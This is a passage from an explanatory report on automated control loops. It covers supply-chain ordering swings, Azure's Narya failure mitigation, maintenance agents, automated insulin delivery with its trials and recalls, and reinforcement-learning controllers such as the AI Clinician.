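where n is the number of periods in the average. It is easy to misread L. In a book chapter on the same work, Chen, Drezner and colleagues, *The Bullwhip Effect*, define it as the lead time plus one. For a four-week average and a two-week lead time, L is 3 and orders have at least 3.6 times the variance of demand. Entering the lead time itself as L would give 2.5, which is the correct figure for a lead time of one week.

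The swings grow along the supply chain. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Logistics and Supply Chain Management* (2009), the ratios for each company multiply, so a second company with the same rule and lead time would send out orders with at least 13 times the original variance. The same notes say that sharing customers' demand data with every company reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Lengthening the average from four weeks to 12 lowers the ratio from 3.6 to 1.6, but the software then takes longer to respond when demand really changes. Keeping the stock target fixed removes this cause, because the company then orders exactly what it used.

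Ordering from failure forecasts can add another kind of swing. Suppose a shortage of bearings lengthens the lead time from six weeks to eight. For the pump in the top row of the earlier table, the chance of failing before a new part arrives rises from 0.003% to 2.3%. Software with a 2% threshold will immediately order a part for it and for many similar pumps. If other plants use the same rule, their orders will worsen the shortage and lengthen the lead time further. Each order is reasonable for the plant that places it, but as in insulin dosing, it is dangerous to act repeatedly before earlier actions have taken effect.

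### Narya, a system that tests its own repairs

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, runs customers' software in virtual machines, with several on each physical server. When a server fails, all of its virtual machines stop. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that forecasts server failures and chooses how to respond without waiting for a person.

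They describe a server failure that Azure predicted but did nothing to prevent. At 6 p.m. on 14 March, Azure's software gave a server with 16 virtual machines a 70% chance of failing. Azure later placed another virtual machine on it. The server crashed about 31 hours later, and a restart failed. Azure took 74 minutes to get the 17 virtual machines running elsewhere. It could probably have moved them in advance by live migration, which transfers a running virtual machine to another server with very little interruption.

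Before Narya, Microsoft handled every predicted server failure the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the server, tried to move the existing ones, waited seven days, forced off any that remained and sent the server for repair. Forcing them off interrupted customers needlessly when the server was still healthy after a week. Because Microsoft always followed the same steps, it also couldn't tell whether another response would have worked better.

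Narya chooses among several actions at random, with set probabilities. For example, it might do nothing to 10% of the servers with a certain warning sign, block new virtual machines on 60%, and move the existing ones off the remaining 30%. It then counts the interruptions that follow each action. In some cases it runs a fixed experiment until one action is clearly best. In others it uses a bandit algorithm, which gradually chooses the better actions more often but keeps trying the rest. Repeated testing matters because the best action can change. For instance, a processor slowing down can be a sign of coming failure until an update makes processors slow down to save energy.

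In nine experiments on live servers, Narya reduced interruptions by 26% on average compared with the fixed plan. Always choosing the best action would have reduced them by 35%. Microsoft's staff ran the experiments, but random assignment makes the result much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The fixed plan also acted on forecasts, so the result suggests that choosing better actions can prevent many interruptions even without better forecasts.

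The approach suits a cloud service like Azure particularly well because Azure has a huge number of similar servers, failures show up quickly, and virtual machines are easy to move. A plant with 40 pumps would need years to collect as much evidence.

Microsoft has continued this work. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates the effects of different actions on unhealthy servers and recommends one. Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, a broader system that builds on Narya, started running in 2024. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, a company blog post by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, reports that it has cut reboots by a further 36% or more, but doesn't give the baseline.

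The newer system also gives the technician a diagnosis of the fault and has a spare part ready when the server comes out of service. If Azure can't move a customer's virtual machine automatically, it notifies the customer, who has to move the machine before a deadline. The same forecast can therefore lead to an automatic intervention for one customer and a recommendation for another.

### What language-model agents add

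Vendors now offer maintenance agents, which use a language model to plan steps and carry them out in other software. IIoT World's *Agentic Maintenance*, an article about a 2026 panel discussion, describes what such an agent does after a failure forecast. The agent searches maintenance logs and manuals for the likely fault, checks the stock of parts, finds a technician who has worked on the machine, looks for the next planned stoppage and writes the work order. If the part is out of stock, the agent can buy it, provided the company has authorised it to.

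According to the article, this reduces two weeks of coordination among three or four people to 30 seconds. But the article gives no measurements to support the claim, and its sponsor, TDK SensEI, also had an executive on the panel. With the costs in the ordering example and a 10% chance of failure within the lead time, ordering two weeks earlier would save about $1,600 on average. The plant would still wait six weeks for the part. It could get much of the same saving without a language model by using a simple rule that orders a spare whenever the forecast chance of failure passes 2%.

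Language models are more useful for the parts of the job that depend on text. A technician's note that a pump "sounds rough after a cold start" may help identify the fault, but a conventional ordering system can't use it. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* describes a system that converts vibration measurements into text, asks a language model to identify the damaged part of the bearing, and searches manuals and the web for a suitable repair. The system recommended an immediate shutdown for one bearing with severe damage, and lubrication and a second check in two weeks for another with slight damage.

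The evidence that these recommendations are good is weak. The developers added artificial faults to bearing data and had a language model score the advice for depth, relevance and specific actions, but they didn't check whether the advice would have fixed a machine. The paper also seems to have swapped two of the frequencies that identify a fault. The balls in a bearing pass a given point on the inner ring more often than one on the outer ring, but the paper lists the higher frequency for the outer ring. This may be only a labelling error, and a technician would probably replace the whole bearing either way. But a language model that scores how specific the advice sounds could easily miss it.

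The best-known tests of agents that reorder stock use vending machines. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock and setting prices. Some models made money on average, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck on irrelevant problems, and they rarely recovered. Newer models have done much better in later versions of the test, but a good average isn't enough for a plant if an occasional run still ends with a large order of bearings it doesn't need.

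In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model tracked inventory and reordered low stock, but it lost money because it gave discounts and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Anthropic later reported better results with newer models, better stock-keeping tools and a requirement to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. These trials are useful, but Anthropic was testing its own model, and running out of snacks is much less serious than running out of pump bearings.

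In interviews for *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, 2026), people who repair gas-turbine parts said they wanted software to offer suggestions they could revise, not make the final decision. The paper cites web pages from 2022, so the interviews probably predate current agents. The resulting system uses decision trees to recommend using a part as it is, repairing it or scrapping it. It chooses the most cautious option whose probability passes a threshold, even if another is more likely. On company data, this reduced the share of cases in which the system underestimated the damage from 8% to 5%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

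A plant considering a maintenance agent could gather similar evidence from its own records. For a few months, the agent could draft orders while the planners continued to place theirs. The plant could then compare the two sets for missing parts, unnecessary stock and wrong diagnoses before giving the agent any money to spend.

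## How a closed loop works, shown on automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is a good test of the fourth premise, that a system's repeated actions keep the process stable, because repeated dosing can overshoot just as repeated ordering can. Randomised trials have measured how well it works, and public records describe many of its failures.

### The parts of the loop

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US medical regulator, divides such a device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator. The control algorithm does several jobs, so an insulin system has five steps:

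1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. It sits in the fluid between cells, where glucose lags behind blood glucose by several minutes.
2. Software estimates the present state, which includes the glucose level, how fast it is changing and how much insulin from earlier doses is still working.
3. In some systems, the software then forecasts where glucose is heading.
4. The controller computes the next dose.
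5. The actuator, which is the pump, pushes that dose through a thin tube under the skin.

The next reading reflects the dose and anything else that happened in the meantime, such as a meal, a run or an infection. Engineers call these disturbances. A loop can respond to a disturbance without identifying it, because high glucose calls for more insulin whether the cause was a meal or an infection. Feedback also makes up for a poor model. If a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL when the model predicted 50, the next readings stay a little high and the controller gives a little more insulin.

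### Two kinds of controller

Engineers set a fixed controller's rule in advance, whereas some newer controllers learn a rule from data. Commercial insulin systems use both main kinds of fixed controller, as Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues explain in *The CRUMB study* (2026). Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and Tandem's t:slim X2 with Control-IQ uses model predictive control (MPC).

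A PID controller adds three corrections to a background rate of insulin. Let e be the reading minus the target. Then

insulin rate = background rate + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of e over time) + K_D × (rate of change of e),

where engineers choose the three K values. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and the reading is 180. With one plausible set of K values, the controller would respond like this, in units of insulin per hour:

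| Part of the formula | What it responds to | Glucose rising by 2 mg/dL a minute | Glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Proportional | A reading 70 above target | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Integral | An average of 20 above target over the past five hours | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Derivative | The trend | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The derivative term lets the controller respond differently to the same reading depending on whether glucose is rising or falling. The integral term corrects errors that persist. For example, an infection might mean the person needs 0.2 units an hour more than the background rate. The proportional term supplies that extra insulin only while glucose is 20 above target, so on its own it would leave glucose at that level. The integral term keeps growing until glucose returns to target.

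The sum can also grow too large if a pump runs at its maximum rate for hours and glucose stays high. The controller may then keep giving extra insulin after glucose has started to fall. Engineers usually deal with this by capping the sum or freezing it while the pump is at its limit.

MPC uses a model of how insulin and food affect glucose. At each step, the software compares possible sequences of future doses and picks the best:

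choose doses u₀, u₁, …, u_N to minimise the sum of (forecast glucose − target)² over the planning period, with each dose between zero and a maximum.

The pump gives only the first dose, u₀. When the next reading arrives, the software discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one. For example, the plan made at noon might be 0.6 units at 12:00, 0.4 at 12:05 and 0.2 at 12:10. If glucose at 12:05 is lower than forecast, the new plan might be 0.1 units at 12:05 and nothing after that.

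Doses can't be negative because the pump can't take insulin back. Designers can also change the formula so that it penalizes a forecast of 60 much more heavily than a forecast of 160, although both are 50 away from a target of 110. Control-IQ forecasts glucose up to half an hour ahead, but insulin acts for much longer, so a system like this needs another way to allow for doses that are still working.

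### Why delay makes a loop overshoot

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. Their glucose is 220 and the target is 110, so they need 2.2 units. A naive controller checks once an hour and gives whatever dose would bring the latest reading down to 110. A better controller calculates the same dose, then subtracts the insulin from earlier doses that has not acted yet.

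| Time | Glucose, naive controller | Dose | Glucose, better controller | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 220 | 2.2 | 220 | 2.2 |
| 1 hour | 193 | 1.65 | 193 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 144 | 0.69 | 165 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 88 | 0 | 138 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 31 | 0 | 110 | 0 |

The naive controller stops after three hours, when glucose is 88. By then it has given 4.5 units, about twice the right amount. An hour later, the insulin still in the body has lowered glucose to 31, low enough to cause a seizure. The sensor was accurate throughout, and each dose would have been right if it had been the only one. In practice, the pump would also cut the background insulin and the liver would release some glucose, so glucose would fall less. But a pump that made this mistake every five minutes would give almost twice the right amount by its second dose.

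Smaller doses help but don't solve the problem. If the naive controller halved every dose, glucose would take an hour longer to come down to the target and would still end up at 64.

The solution is to keep track of insulin on board, which Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, define as the insulin from earlier doses that is still acting in the body. The dose is then

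dose = (glucose − target) / (fall per unit) − insulin on board.

If glucose is 220, the target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and 1.0 unit is still active, the dose is (220 − 110)/50 − 1.0, or 1.2 units.

No sensor measures insulin on board, so the software estimates it from recorded doses and an assumption about how long insulin lasts. If 1.5 units are actually active in this example, the same 1.2-unit dose takes glucose to 85 instead of 110. The opposite error happens when insulin leaks out before it reaches the body. The software then counts the leaked insulin as active and withholds doses the person needs.

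The FDA guidance suggests that makers consider limiting the total a device can deliver over time, including any drug "the body has not yet responded to". It also warns about copying a dosing rule from a clinical study into a device that acts more often. A dose table that is safe when a nurse uses it hourly may be unsafe when software applies it every five minutes, for the reason shown above.

### What a biased sensor does

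Feedback can correct for a wrong model because the mistake shows up in the readings. It can't correct for wrong readings. Suppose a sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high. A patient at a healthy 110 appears to be at 170, so the controller gives 1.2 units and brings the reading down to 110. The patient's glucose is now 50, which is dangerously low, and the loop will keep it there:

true glucose = target − sensor error.

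Here, a better controller does more harm because it keeps the patient's glucose closer to the wrong level, while the pump's log would show almost perfect control for the day.

The same sensor could mislead a person who injects insulin, but they would make a few decisions a day instead of hundreds. They might also feel shaky and check with a finger-prick test. Someone using a pump can do this too, but not while asleep, which is when they rely on the pump most. The FDA therefore warns in its guidance that a sensor accurate enough to use alone may not be accurate enough for a closed loop.

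A sensor error could distort both the treatment and the measure of its success. Researchers most often judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and they usually calculate it from glucose sensor readings. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months, provides a separate check.

### What the trials found

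The 2019 trial of Control-IQ followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, for six months. Researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of them to the closed loop. The others used a glucose sensor and a pump that didn't adjust itself. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology*, a press release from the university whose research led to Control-IQ, reports the gain as 2.6 hours a day.

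Everyone in this trial had a sensor and a pump, so it comes closer than most to isolating the effect of automatic adjustment. The closed loop also reduced HbA1c, which is measured from blood, by 0.33 percentage points more than the comparison treatment, so overly favorable sensor readings can't explain the whole benefit. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials and found a similar difference of 0.38 points.

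The Control-IQ group also spent about 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, and nobody in either group had a severe low. These results are good evidence that the loop doesn't usually overshoot in ordinary use. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. UVA Health attributed this to a problem with the equipment that carries insulin from the pump.

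A newer trial tested automated delivery in type 2 diabetes, in which the body usually still makes some insulin. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 319 adults on insulin to either automated delivery or their existing method for 13 weeks. Both groups had glucose sensors.

| | Automated delivery | Existing method |
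|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 8.2% to 7.3% | 8.1% to 7.7% |
| Time in range | 48% to 64% | 51% to 52% |

After adjustment, automated delivery lowered HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points more than the existing method and increased the time glucose stayed in the target range by 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Low blood sugar was rare in both groups, although one person on automated delivery had a severe episode. Tandem, which makes Control-IQ, paid for the trial.

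*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found a larger gain of 22 points. The trials averaged fewer than 80 people each, and small trials often exaggerate benefits, so the 14-point figure may be a better guide to what patients can expect.

### Doing without meal announcements

Hybrid systems still depend on the user to announce meals, so that the pump can start giving insulin before glucose readings rise. A controller that relies on feedback alone has to wait for the rise and then catch up. But *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that people forget to announce meals or misjudge the carbohydrates in them.

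Lo Presti and colleagues measured the difference in 20 adolescents who ate the same breakfasts, each with about 30 g of carbohydrate, with and without announcing them. Two hours after eating, glucose had risen by an average of 31 mg/dL when breakfast was announced and 72 mg/dL when it wasn't. By four hours, it was almost back to its starting level in both cases. The participants spent slightly more time below 70 mg/dL after announced meals, probably because the dose for the meal was sometimes too large.

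After unannounced meals, glucose rose by 56 mg/dL in participants with the PID system and 87 mg/dL in those with the MPC system. This doesn't show that PID is the better kind of controller, because the researchers randomised the order of the meals but not the devices. Participants kept their own devices, ten of each kind, and the two devices used different glucose sensors.

Software that responds quickly enough to handle unannounced meals may also respond to sensor noise as if it were a meal. Lal and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the open-source project OpenAPS, report that some OpenAPS users already skip meal announcements. The OpenAPS software gives frequent small doses when glucose rises unexpectedly and reduces background insulin to compensate.

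The CLOSE-IT trial tested this approach in adults with type 1 diabetes. All of them announced meals for 12 weeks, and researchers then randomly assigned half to stop for another 12 weeks. In preliminary results reported by Lal and colleagues, glucose was in the target range 66% of the time without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, which met the trial's standard for showing that stopping announcements was no worse. However, the uncertainty in that estimate allows for a loss of up to 6.2 points, or about an hour and a half a day. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

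In an earlier study, Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a camp tried three ways of handling meals for three days each. Time in range was between 80% and 83% with all three, including the one without meal announcements, but the study was too small to detect modest differences.

Companies are now testing their own versions. In CamDiab's CLEAR study, 26 adults and 12 adolescents used CamAPS Liberty, and their time in range improved by 13% over eight weeks. *Spannende Kongress-Neuigkeiten zu AID-Systemen* (diabetes-news, 2026), a German report from a medical congress, adds that Liberty has a CE mark, a step towards selling it in Europe. The report doesn't mention a comparison group, and the participants had only moderate glucose control beforehand, so some might have improved anyway. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a first trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm, in which 24 adults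 used meal announcements differently in three consecutive three-week phases. The early results suggest that Vivera can meet glucose targets without meal announcements.

Type 2 diabetes may be an easier place to start, because many patients still make some of their own insulin. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes COYOTE, a planned 26-week randomised trial in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes. The trial will compare standard insulin treatment with a system that works without meal announcements.

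Companies and researchers don't agree on what "fully closed loop" means. Some apply the term to any system that works without meal announcements, while others reserve it for systems that need no input from the user. According to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a new framework from the research charity Breakthrough T1D sets out what a system must achieve to qualify, whatever technology it uses. In the meantime, patients choosing a pump can ask whether they would still have to announce meals or exercise.

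### Failures outside the trials

Trials can show that a system helps on average but are unlikely to reveal rare faults. In the 2019 trial, 112 people used the closed loop for half a year, or 56 years of use in total. If a fault seriously harmed one user in 1,000 each year, the trial would have had about a 5% chance of including a case. Among 100,000 users, the same fault would harm about 100 people a year.

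FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in version 7.9 of Tandem's software. When the pump lost contact with its sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software miscalculated the trend across the gap, so the pump could give too much or too little insulin.

An error in the trend can change the dose a lot. Suppose glucose was 260 before a 20-minute gap and 220 after it, so it was falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. Projecting that trend half an hour ahead gives 160. If software got the direction wrong, it would forecast 280, even though both readings were correct. That difference would change the dose by 2.4 units of insulin.

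Tandem phoned the affected customers in February 2025 and told them to turn off Control-IQ+, the automatic dosing feature. The pumps could still deliver insulin at preset rates. The record lists only 63 t:slim X2 pumps, though the defect also affected Tandem's smaller Mobi pump. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

In August 2025, Tandem began another recall because pumps with certain later software versions could give an unexpected automatic dose when paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025), a copy of the FDA record, lists low glucose as the possible result. The user may find out about such a dose only after the insulin is in their body. This recall is in a less serious class but covers 122,958 pumps, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

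A loop can also fail when its software works. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) covers 1,240,115 disposable pumps, or Pods, made by Insulet. A manufacturing defect could tear the soft tube inside a Pod, causing insulin to leak into the device instead of reaching the user. The controller responds to rising glucose by increasing the insulin dose, but some of the added insulin leaks too.

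The Omnipod limits automatic delivery. If it reaches the limit while glucose stays high, it alerts the user to check their glucose and take action. The FDA notes that this alert responds to persistent high glucose and does not detect the leak. A large meal or an illness could also set it off, so the user still has to work out that the Pod is the problem. A small leak might never trigger it. In the same record, the FDA warns that some defective Pods give no alarm at all.

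In November 2025, Abbott told customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were reading too low. By 14 November, it had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to an FDA alert. FOX 13 News' *FDA* (2026) gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, and reports that Abbott traced the fault to one production line.

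The alert describes patients making wrong decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, because they trusted the readings. According to diabetes-news, some closed-loop systems, including CamAPS Liberty, can use these sensor models. In such a system, a reading 60 mg/dL too low would lead the controller to hold glucose at 170 mg/dL instead of 110. The alert doesn't mention closed loops, so it doesn't show whether this happened to anyone or whether closed loops caused any of the deaths.

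### Fallback modes

A fallback mode is the state a system enters when it detects a fault and stops acting automatically. Insulin pumps routinely leave automatic control. In the 2019 trial, the typical user spent about 10% of the time, or more than two hours a day, outside closed-loop mode.

The safest fallback depends on the process. A factory can often stop a pump with a faulty controller, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. The FDA guidance gives the example of a device that loses its sensor, alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a preset rate. Tandem in effect asked customers to do this by hand when it told them to turn off Control-IQ+.

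Some pumps stop completely, even for faults unrelated to delivering insulin. The Tandem Mobi has a small motor that vibrates to alert the user. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0427-2026* describes a software error that could make the pump falsely report that this motor had failed, then stop delivering insulin and receiving sensor readings. MedTech Dive reports that the recall covered more than 17,700 devices and that Tandem knew of four serious injuries. Separately, faulty speaker wiring could shut down the t:slim X2 pump, a problem for which the FDA lists 59 injuries and no deaths.

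If a pump can't alert its user directly, keeping up its background rate and sending a warning to the user's phone would often be safer than stopping, provided the phone is nearby. Stopping guards against a later fault that the user might not learn about, but it is nearly certain to cause harm if the user doesn't act.

A fallback also has to give people time to respond. Under the FDA guidance, makers should consider how fast a user can react, what training they need and whether they can easily take over. When automatic control resumes, the device should ask what treatment the user gave in the meantime. Suppose someone with a glucose of 220 injected 2 units during a fault and all of it is still active. With the figures used earlier, the right additional dose is 0.2 units, but a pump with no record of the injection would give 2.2.

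### The same hazards in hospitals

The guidance also covers machines that adjust anaesthetics, ventilators that adjust oxygen, and pumps that control blood pressure. It sorts their hazards into three groups:

| Source of the hazard | Example with insulin | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Exercise makes insulin work better than usual | An anaesthetic lowers the blood pressure that another loop is controlling |
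| The device | A sensor loses its connection or a tube leaks | Electrical surgical tools distort the brain signals that guide an anaesthetic |
| The user | Someone turns off automatic dosing and forgets to turn it back on | Staff lose track of the patient's condition because the device does the adjusting |

The user group includes automation bias, but a loop can also hide the evidence that even a careful person would look for. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and an automatic pump keeps raising the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure. The pressure stays normal, so the monitor's alarm doesn't sound, although a nurse adjusting the drug by hand would notice the growing dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show how much drug they are giving now and gave earlier, with alarms where necessary. For an insulin user with a leaking Pod, an unusual rise in automatic delivery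 could be a similar clue.

Sensor error matters in hospitals too. A ventilator for newborns is supposed to control the oxygen in arterial blood, but staff can't keep taking blood samples, so the device relies on a light sensor on the skin. These sensors can be less accurate when oxygen is low, which is when the baby most needs the right amount. The guidance asks makers to measure how well such a substitute reading matches the real quantity in the device's intended patients.

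None of this is legally binding, and the guidance says it doesn't provide specific recommendations on machine learning. But it asks makers who use machine learning to describe the model and its training, explain how the training and test data represent the intended patients, and discuss the design and test plan with the agency. It also notes that a controller's design affects how well people can understand it and how they can test it. An engineer can examine the three terms of a PID controller one by one to see how each responds to a delay or a faulty reading. A neural network that chooses doses is harder to break down this way, so its maker has to rely more on testing, including under conditions that rarely occur in patients.

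## Controllers that learn what to do

Engineers wrote the rules for the insulin controllers described above, including the three K values in PID and the model of glucose in MPC. In reinforcement learning, engineers decide what counts as a good result, and the software learns from experience which action to take in each situation. This can help when a process is too complicated for anyone to write a good rule, but the learned rule may be wrong in ways its designers never considered.

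### States, actions and rewards

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Two engines burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler makes only heat, and a store keeps heat for later. The problem has four parts:

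- State: what the controller observes, such as storage temperatures, heat demand, electricity prices and which machines are running.
- Action: what it does. Every three minutes, it sets each engine and the boiler to off or to one of two temperatures, and tells the store to charge, discharge or do nothing.
- Reward: a number that scores each step. Here it is the cost of gas, electricity and maintenance, counted as a negative, with further penalties for such things as heat below the target temperature and switching machines on.
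- Return: the total of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less.

In symbols,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The software looks for the policy, or rule from states to actions, with the highest expected return. One common method estimates the return that would follow each action in each state, switches to the actions with the highest estimates, and then estimates again.

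The discount factor, γ, can greatly affect how far ahead a controller plans. With three-minute steps and a γ of 0.99, a euro saved this time tomorrow is worth less than a cent today, so the controller gains almost nothing by storing heat for tomorrow's price peak. With a γ of 0.999, the same euro is worth 62 cents.

The experience can come from a simulator, from old records or from the live process.

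### Learning in a simulator

A controller can make thousands of mistakes in a simulator without breaking anything. A digital twin is a simulator of a particular plant that engineers keep matched to measurements from that plant.

No simulator is exact, and a learned controller tends to exploit its errors. The Darmstadt controller chooses among 81 combinations of settings. Suppose all 81 would cost the same in the real plant, but the simulator gets each cost wrong by a random amount, typically 5%. The combination that looks cheapest will then seem about 12% cheaper than it is. The controller will choose it and save nothing in the real plant.

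Engineers calibrated the Darmstadt simulator with real data, and over a two-day check its totals were within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. They then compared the learned controller with the factory's existing rules, over 90 days in simulation and three days in the real plant:

| | Simulation, existing rules | Simulation, learned | Real plant, existing rules | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
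| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Mean running time of the engines (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The learned controller was 18% cheaper in simulation but slightly more expensive in reality. Three days is a short test, and the two real runs started from different conditions, so the small cost difference may mean little. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it was three times as large as under the existing rules.

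The controller also failed to exploit changing electricity prices, even in simulation. It kept switching the store between charging and discharging and never used the second engine. Lademann and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reward weights, a discount factor that undervalued future rewards, and the lack of forecasts among the controller's inputs. Those inputs included the current electricity price but no forecast of later prices, so the controller could hardly plan for them.

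A chemical plant in Japan had more success. Operators there had been setting the valves on a distillation column by hand, because rain and snow disturbed the column in ways that conventional controllers couldn't handle. The automation company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, trained a controller in a simulator built from the plant's design data. They checked its decisions against past records, then against live data, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed. They connected it to the valves only after these checks, and left the plant's existing safety systems in place. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022 and that the products met the required standard.

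After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year, and the plant then formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) says that the same model kept working through summer and winter and after changes made during the shutdown, and that it used 40% less steam than people operating the valves manually. These are the companies' own figures, and the Darmstadt controller had a harder baseline because it had to improve on automatic rules that already worked well.

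Researchers are also developing formal checks for this step. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), for example, proposes a statistical test that approves a trained controller, rejects it or abstains. If the test abstains, a conventional controller stays in use.

### The AI Clinician

Hospitals can't let software try out drug doses on patients in intensive care, but they have records of what doctors gave and what happened next. A patient with sepsis usually gets fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays low, drugs called vasopressors to raise it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still debate the right balance between the two treatments.

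In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn from patient records how to balance fluids and vasopressors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains how their system, the AI Clinician, works. The researchers took the records of 17,083 patients from a US database, divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states, each a group of similar conditions. For each state, the AI Clinician recommends a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. It was rewarded only at the end, with +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

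Komorowski and colleagues estimated that these recommendations would on average do better than the doctors' decisions, although no patient had been treated on the AI Clinician's advice. In a separate group of patients, deaths were lowest where the doctors happened to give the doses it would have chosen.

Estimating how a policy would perform from data produced by a different one is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient's history a weight:

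weight = the product, over all the blocks, of (probability that the learned policy gives this dose) / (probability that the doctors give this dose).

The estimate is the weighted average of the returns. The weighting follows the same idea as counting one seized pump as five when the software leaves only one pump in five alone. That software records its own probabilities, but analysts have to estimate the probabilities of the doctors' choices.

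### Why critics doubted the estimate

Few patients have histories that match a learned policy. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), published a few months before the AI Clinician, explains that importance sampling in effect keeps only the histories that do. Suppose a patient's record covers three days, divided into 18 four-hour blocks, and the policy always recommends one particular dose. If doctors give that dose half the time, the chance they give it in all 18 blocks is about 1 in 260,000, so a database of 17,083 patients will probably contain no match. If they give it 80% of the time, about 300 patients will match. Other estimators use partial matches but can introduce bias, and the paper describes all of them as unreliable for sepsis.

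Learned policies can also differ a lot from what doctors do. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time and gave no treatment about 25% of the time. All the learned policies in that study chose some treatment more often than the doctors did.

The sparse reward makes the shortage of data worse. Each patient contributes only one result, survival or death, for a long series of decisions, and that result doesn't show which decisions mattered. With 300 matching patients and a death rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so a policy that saved three more patients in every hundred could easily look useless or harmful.

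The most serious problem is confounding by severity that the records don't capture. Suppose the dose of a drug makes no difference, and 200 patients look identical in the data, but doctors can see that half of them are much sicker. They give the sicker half a high dose, and 40% die. They give the others a low dose, and 10% die. A system that learns from these records will recommend the low dose for everyone and predict that 10% will die, when the true figure is 25%. Patients whose doctors gave the dose the system recommends will also have the lowest death rate, which is the pattern that Komorowski and colleagues reported.

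This makes the pattern weak evidence that the AI Clinician's advice was right, though it doesn't prove the advice was wrong. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis, as one would expect if the policy reflected a correlation between heavy treatment and death rather than a causal effect.

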